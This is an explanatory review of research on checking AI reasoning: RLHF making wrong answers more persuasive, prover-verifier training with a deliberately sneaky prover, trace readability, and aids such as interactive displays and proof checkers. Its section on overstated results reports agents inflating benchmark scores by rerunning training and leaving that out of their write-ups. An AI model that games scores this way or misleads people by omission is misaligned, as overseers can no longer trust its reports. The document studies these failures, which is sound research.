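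Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Each model then gave its own estimate. One source sometimes backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share of about 75%, a sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

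Pradhan and Goley measured how far this source moved the model's estimate:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (this source's figure − average of the other sources)

An influence of 0 means the model went with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted this source's figure. In one example, the others averaged about 82% and this source's figure was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow but still answered 52–55%, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

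The table shows average influence when no other source supported the figure. In the checklist condition, the prompt listed the specific statistical problems the model should look for.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
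| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics were nearly as influential as valid ones. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim about customers on its own. But they rarely spotted the planted flaw in a marketing claim, and they also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

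In Pradhan and Goley's tests, the checklist widened the gap between how all six models treated valid and impossible statistics, and GPT-5.4 discounted impossible statistics far more than valid ones. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that prompting makes models sceptical of all evidence instead of helping them tell good from bad. However, the checklist is unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

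If people reading the same chats were equally impressed by the impossible statistics, a model's trust ratings could closely match people's ratings while both were wrong. Pradhan and Goley argue that people stop trusting precise numbers once they recognise them as impossible, but their experiment included only models.

When a mathematical proof has no answer key, an expert's mark can serve as the ground truth. In the *QEDBENCH* example described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost full marks to a proof with a missing assumption, while a human expert gave it only half. The judge was too generous, as Tiwari's two judges were. Agreement with the expert is more informative here than agreement with ordinary readers would be, because a reader who doesn't know that the assumption matters would probably have given the proof a high mark too.

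## Does training on ratings make wrong reasoning more convincing?

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. If raters accept some wrong answers, training rewards the model for those answers too, and the model may learn to write more of them. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

### How selection works

The usual way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

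Suppose a model answers questions like the train problem. Raters accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its smooth wrong ones, such as the chain that turns 95 minutes into 1 hour 45. They accept 30% of its clumsy wrong ones, such as a chain in which the train arrives before it leaves. After each round of training, the model produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the answers raters accepted. If it starts with 50 right, 20 smooth wrong and 30 clumsy wrong answers, raters accept 45, 14 and 9 of them. In the next round, 45 out of every 68 answers, or 66%, are right.

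| Model | Right | Smooth wrong | Clumsy wrong | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve some problems, before training | 50% | 20% | 30% | 68% | 46% |
| The same model after two rounds | 76.4% | 18.5% | 5.1% | 83.2% | 61.4% |
| Can't solve any, before training | 0% | 40% | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| The same model after two rounds | 0% | 78.4% | 21.6% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

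The share of wrong answers that raters accept rises equally in both cases, because training removes clumsy errors faster than smooth ones. But the first model makes far fewer errors after training, and its false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) falls from 34% to 17%. The second model never gives a right answer, yet its approval rises by 15 points. Training on ratings is therefore most dangerous when the model can't find the right answer or the rater can't recognise it.

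Real training is less direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual goal as maximising the learned reward while staying close to a fixed starting model. With the standard penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move further, like extra rounds in the table. The paper applies this framework to sycophancy, which it measures as how often a model agrees with a false belief in the prompt. If raters like agreement, a chain that derives 11:25 for a user who suggested 11:25 may earn a higher reward than a correction.

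### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes wrong reasoning more convincing, using two small models that are now obsolete. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program to solve a problem.

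The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this method because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

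People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted: before | Wrong answers accepted: after | Judgments that were mistaken: before | Judgments that were mistaken: after |
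|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wrong-answer acceptance covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of their outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points.

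More leniency alone would also have raised acceptance of right answers. If the share of right answers stayed the same, the change in their acceptance follows from the published figures:

change in right-answer acceptance = (change in approval − change in mistaken judgments) ÷ (2 × share of right answers)

With about half the reading answers right, this gives a fall of roughly 10 points for the task-specific reward and a rise of 2 for the general one. For programming, the change is close to zero. So people seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept both.

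Raters spent about as long on the trained model's outputs as on the starting model's. According to Wen and colleagues, the starting model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

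Training changed the programs in a similar way. For one problem, the model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests before training and only 26.8% after, but the later program passed every test the rater wrote. It was also harder to read, so the rater had to depend more on those tests.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made the main challenge to these results in December 2025, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut each reading passage to 482 tokens during training, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

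These conditions closely resemble those of the second model in the illustration above. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so there was little to reward besides a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Because that decline disappeared while text was still missing, the result weakens their claim that the missing text fully explained the original pattern.

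The corrected run also doesn't settle whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Llama 3.1 still got 28% of answers wrong, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Acceptance of those wrong answers could have risen along with accuracy, as it does in the illustration.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long article. Some raters are hurried, but the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard practice. The reading results are better evidence about training with badly informed raters than about RLHF in general.

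The programming result holds up better to the criticism. Training cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from automated tests chosen to resemble people's checks, so the result is not, strictly speaking, about training on ratings.

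*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. True but misleading statements and unverified claims rose by about 4% each. These figures don't show whether anyone believed what the model wrote.

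### Training for correctness instead

When an answer key exists, a developer can reward right answers instead of high ratings. Wen and colleagues tried this too, and the resulting model was more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. But Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that right answers can come with reasoning that is hard to follow.

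In one study, researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles.

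The reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch. Any solution at or below the average received −1. One above the average received its lead over the average, as a gain if it suited the role and as a loss if it didn't. For three solutions to the train problem, the rewards might be:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
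|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 4 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but smooth | 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right but muddled | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A model in the helpful role gets no more reward for a right answer with muddled working than for a wrong answer with smooth working. Training for correctness alone would have rewarded right answers equally, whether their working was clear or muddled.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. The model solved more problems than at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax".

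The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

In another version, the prover had no assigned role and the verifier's score was its only reward. This version is closest to ordinary RLHF, with a model in place of the human raters. The researchers continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which shows that a prover can earn high scores with mostly wrong solutions. Retraining the verifier on the resulting errors generally made it harder to fool, but people became no better at judging the solutions. This result for people and the finding that sneaky solutions became harder for them to catch both came from a pilot study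 that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

These results cover one set of easy problems with known answers, and forcing the model to solve them in readable prose may have lowered its accuracy more than necessary. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. Current products do something similar when they show a summary instead of the trace (see the first section), but a summary written to be readable isn't necessarily easy to check.

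### Useful traces and readable traces

Later evidence also suggests that the reasoning that helps a model most may not be the easiest for people to read. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives a fuller account of the experiment in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, mentioned earlier. The researchers trained small models on four kinds of reasoning about dates, such as which job a person held while working somewhere else. Four groups of 25 people each rated one kind, using the same five questions.

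| Rating (1–5) | R1 traces | Summaries of R1 traces | Post-hoc explanations | Traces built by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People rated DeepSeek R1's traces the least interpretable and found them the most tiring. Yet training on them produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, all but Qwen3-8B. Of the four kinds of trace, those built by rule produced the least accurate models, though people generally rated them highest.

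Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on answers without traces, and on right answers paired with deliberately wrong traces. For three of the models, accuracy was:

| Model | No trace | Correct traces built by rule | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two smallest models did better with wrong traces than with correct ones, so a model can learn to give right answers from reasoning that doesn't support them. With correct traces, the larger Llama model did slightly better than with wrong ones and less than a point worse than with no trace. The conflict between readability and accuracy may therefore be smaller in larger models, though one model is little evidence for a trend.

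The ratings partly reflect length. One R1 trace is a long discussion of which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while in the European Parliament, including whether party membership counts. The trace built by rule has only two sentences, which give the type of overlap and the dates of one job, but not when Collard was in parliament or why party membership doesn't count. People still gave traces of this kind 4.72 out of 5 for having no major gaps. They could see the missing dates in the list of facts beside the trace, but a developer who trained on such ratings could end up rewarding omissions.

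The experiment supports Bhambri and colleagues' recommendation to develop explanations for people separately from the traces used in training. It doesn't show that readable reasoning is more misleading, since participants didn't have to judge whether the answers were right.

### Overstated results from current models

Some researchers now avoid human raters by using benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception, and the methods were judged by their benchmark scores. The best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for. This test matters because agents can inflate benchmark scores too.

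*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips to invent a training method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

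Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky run would make a useless method look better. In their working, both acknowledged that this would inflate the scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew heavily on existing work.

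Owen and Bye note that the descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue. The descriptions misled readers by leaving out information, which is also the hardest flaw for people and LLM judges to notice in a chain of thought. Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking the agents' work as well as the write-ups.

This experiment does not show that training on ratings was the cause. Owen and Bye consider reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) likely, but they can't tell to what extent the behavior was deliberate, confused or incoherent. A model could also learn to inflate results from training on automatically scored tasks or from imitating research papers that oversell their findings. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without human ratings, give them the same research task, and compare their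 write-ups with what they actually did.

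## What helps people check reasoning instead of taking it on faith?

To make people better at checking reasoning, a remedy has to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′). If it only makes them stricter, they reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. Showing people arguments for and against an answer seems mainly to make them stricter. The evidence is better for displays that break the reasoning into parts, and best for proof checkers, though proof checkers work only on claims that someone can state formally.

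### Interactive displays

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment with 125 students that compared ordinary text with three interactive displays of the same chains of thought. The interactive displays showed the question and a summary of its key numbers on the left and the reasoning on the right, with each quantity in the same color wherever it appeared.

| Display | How it might show the smooth train chain | Chains judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per chain |
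|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Paragraphs | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | One step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | A line such as "journey = 1 h 45 min", beside a list of current values | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | An arrow from a box marked "95 min" to a box marked "1 h 45 min" | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than stepped text. It also doesn't show that any display saves time, since times varied widely from chain to chain and no two displays differed significantly.

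Students could have scored higher by being more suspicious, because only one chain in ten was correct (about 31 judgments per display). Zhou and colleagues plot the results for the correct chains but don't state the false-alarm rates, so d′ can't be calculated. The scores do show that the graph helped students catch more errors. However they judged the correct chains, students with ordinary text caught at most 82% of the wrong ones, and those with the graph caught at least 84%.

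The rise from 66% to 85% in finding the faulty step is better evidence of a real improvement. Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain it, because the chains had four to seven steps and a student who distrusted every chain would still have had to work out which step was wrong.

It is less clear which feature helped. The summary of key numbers may have mattered as much as the graph or the code, because it let students compare each step with the question without rereading it. In the experiment, the displays came from chains in which tags already marked every fact, calculation and error. A chatbot would have to build the display from its own untagged reasoning, and if it misread the question, the summary could repeat the mistake.

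The paper also has a reporting error. It gives the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The comparisons between pairs of displays have their own results and don't depend on the overall one.

### Does a plan make errors easier to find?

Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning itself. They had GPT-5 solve each problem in six formats. In one, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In another, it split the problem into smaller questions. The counts for three of the formats, with and without planted errors, were:

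| | Plain chain | Plan first | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chains flagged | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Flawed chains flagged | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) |
| Right step named, among flawed chains where people named a step | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Votes for most helpful format | 11 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

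Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that make checking harder. But the plan-first format won by only two votes, and people rated the plain chain of thought highest for how much they would rely on it and how easy it was to understand.

The difference in false alarms, 2 against 5 out of 26, is also weak evidence. If the two formats were equally likely to cause false alarms, a gap at least that large would still occur about 42% of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a flag, so some of these people may have been unsure rather than seeing an error that wasn't there. By these counts, people told flawed chains from clean ones about equally well with either format (d′ was about 2.8 with the plain chain and 2.6 with the plan).

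Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in finding the faulty step. People named the right step in 21 of 24 flawed plain chains and 12 of 24 flawed plan-first chains (p ≈ 0.01). But the flawed chains in each format came from only six problems, and the planted errors may have been harder to pin down in the plan-first versions. None of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan-first chain chose the error type that the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chains. For example, a false assumption that appears in both the plan and the solution could reasonably count as an error in either place.

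These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who kept the reasoning the same and changed how people moved through it. A plan, by contrast, adds more text for people to check.

### Percentages instead of prose

Another option is to show people how confident the model is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with percentages showing the model's confidence in each possible answer. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions.

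| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Percentages | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
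| LSAT | Percentages | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer from the AI, people had to reject it and also find the right one. Someone who rightly distrusted the AI but chose another wrong answer counts as a failure, so these figures can't be used to calculate d′.

On the puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many wrong answers with percentages as with explanations. But the paper reports this only as a description of the sample, because the differences among the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and percentages also came from different models, the explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the percentages from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each model so that both would be right 60% of the time. People may have corrected more of DCNet's mistakes because its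 puzzles were easier for them.

On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations raised both figures, which neither greater suspicion nor greater trust could easily do alone. This is some of the best evidence that written reasoning can help people judge an answer. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it told ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every answer option instead of defending only one. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers. (The paper again prints one test result for two measures, accuracy and the correction of wrong answers, so at least one is probably a mistake.)

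Percentages help only if they fall when the model is likely to be wrong. ChatGPT-5 stated its own percentages for the LSAT questions and often gave very high ones to wrong answers. DCNet's were more spread out. Cohen and colleagues also calculated that a rule would have reached 69.5% accuracy by accepting DCNet's answer whenever its top two percentages were more than 10 points apart and otherwise keeping the person's answer. The same people achieved 60.5% when they made every decision themselves, so they did not fully use the information in the percentages.

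An earlier experiment also suggests that an explanation may add little to a good confidence score. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged beer reviews with help from an AI. People were 82% accurate alone, and the AI was 84% accurate. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further.

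Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their answers without making those answers more accurate. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

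### The cost of checking

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may have worked better on the LSAT because the questions were also in words, while on a visual puzzle people have to translate each sentence back into shapes. However, they used a different model for each task, which could also explain the difference.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give a more general account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. Put simply, a check is worthwhile when

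chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot's arrival time is wrong, and a mistake would mean an hour's wait. Checking a timetable that always reveals the mistake saves six minutes on average, so it is worth spending a minute on the timetable but not twenty minutes on a long reasoning trace. On this view, someone who accepts an answer without reading the reasoning may be making a reasonable choice about their time. An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer much less work than solving the problem. This adds the question of effort to Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

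Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it gave always passed through a wall. The main results were:

- A highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong answers in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in small or medium ones, where they could solve the maze themselves with less effort.
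- Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than the bare answer in mazes of any size.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The highlighted paths made people stricter and, in the large mazes, also more accurate overall. Because 80% of the AI's answers were right, rejecting answers indiscriminately would probably have lowered accuracy.

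Only the written directions didn't help, and they are the explanation most like a chain of thought. They described the same path as the highlights, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. The blue path worked so well because the software had already found the error. A chatbot's display could mark a false sum in the same way, but no program can locate the error in most written arguments.

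### Making people answer first

Some designers try to make people think by slowing them down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions. They tested three in a task where people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it. The simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

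When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with these designs and 64% of the time when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the designs and 8% without them. People with no AI help found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs undid only part of the harm from bad advice.

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). Since they did better with the designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that they followed about 67% of its right suggestions with the designs and 72% without them. Because those averages are rounded, they give only a rough estimate of d′, a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong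 ones, at roughly 0.5 with the designs and 0.2 without. The designs may therefore have helped people tell the two apart a little better, as well as making them accept fewer suggestions.

The results don't single out answering first, because the researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them.

Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but their confidence in their own answer influences whether they switch. In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. Relying on confidence in this way protects people from bad advice only when their confidence is justified.

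Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested other interventions with a language model. All 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and two questions about the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so helps. Some people saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. The others saw it in one of three forms:

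- with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- with the final answer removed, so that people had to work it out from the argument or calculation

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and hidden answers made people reject more wrong advice, but people also tended to reject more right advice. The disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake. It was the only one of the three interventions to improve the study's main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. None of them improved this measure on the bean questions.

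That ratio can be misleading, because it rises when people become stricter, even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rater A, from the section on measurement, accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. If A became stricter and accepted only 60% of right answers, with no change in d′, A would accept about 31% of wrong ones and the ratio would rise to almost 2. The disclaimer's result is more convincing than the ratio alone, because people also followed more of the right advice. But the result comes from two LSAT questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

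Highlighting improbable words has a different weakness. A model may give a word a low probability because several others would work equally well, and it may give a false statement a high probability. For example, if it gave a high probability to "95 minutes is 1 hour 45 minutes", the highlighting would draw readers' attention away from the error.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly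 400 without any.

Lean is a proof checker. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks whether every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Confident wording and length make no difference. A missing step, which people and LLM judges often overlook, makes the check fail unless Lean can fill the gap itself. A sign error would normally make it fail too.

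For the train problem, 9:40 is 580 minutes after midnight and 11:15 is 675. Lean would accept a proof that 580 + 95 = 675 and reject any attempt to prove that 580 + 95 = 685, which would put the arrival at 11:25. But if the model made the smooth chain's mistake while translating the question and entered the journey as 1 hour 45, or 105 minutes, Lean would accept a proof that 580 + 105 = 685, because the arithmetic is correct even though the journey time is wrong.

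A reader still has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the paper, including the definitions, which can differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that relies on this rule could mean something other than what a mathematician would expect. The reader also has to look for extra assumptions, because Lean lets authors add their own axioms or leave a placeholder where part of a proof should be. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, including any placeholders, but someone has to decide whether they are acceptable.

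Formal proof code may cover only part of a manuscript. If it proves one key lemma, the rest of the argument is as uncertain as before. A theorem that passes formal checking is very unlikely to be false, but a result that nobody has formalised may still be correct.

Proof checkers greatly reduce the work of checking, since a reader can often examine a one-page statement and its definitions instead of a fifty-page proof. They don't make the proof easier to understand, so a mathematician who wants to reuse its main idea still needs a good explanation. The formal proof also doesn't have to show how the model found the result, so it can't be used to judge whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful.

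Most questions people ask chatbots cannot be fully expressed in formal terms. A program can confirm the arithmetic in a drug dose, for example, but a pharmacist still has to check that the model used the right patient's weight and that the drug suits the patient.
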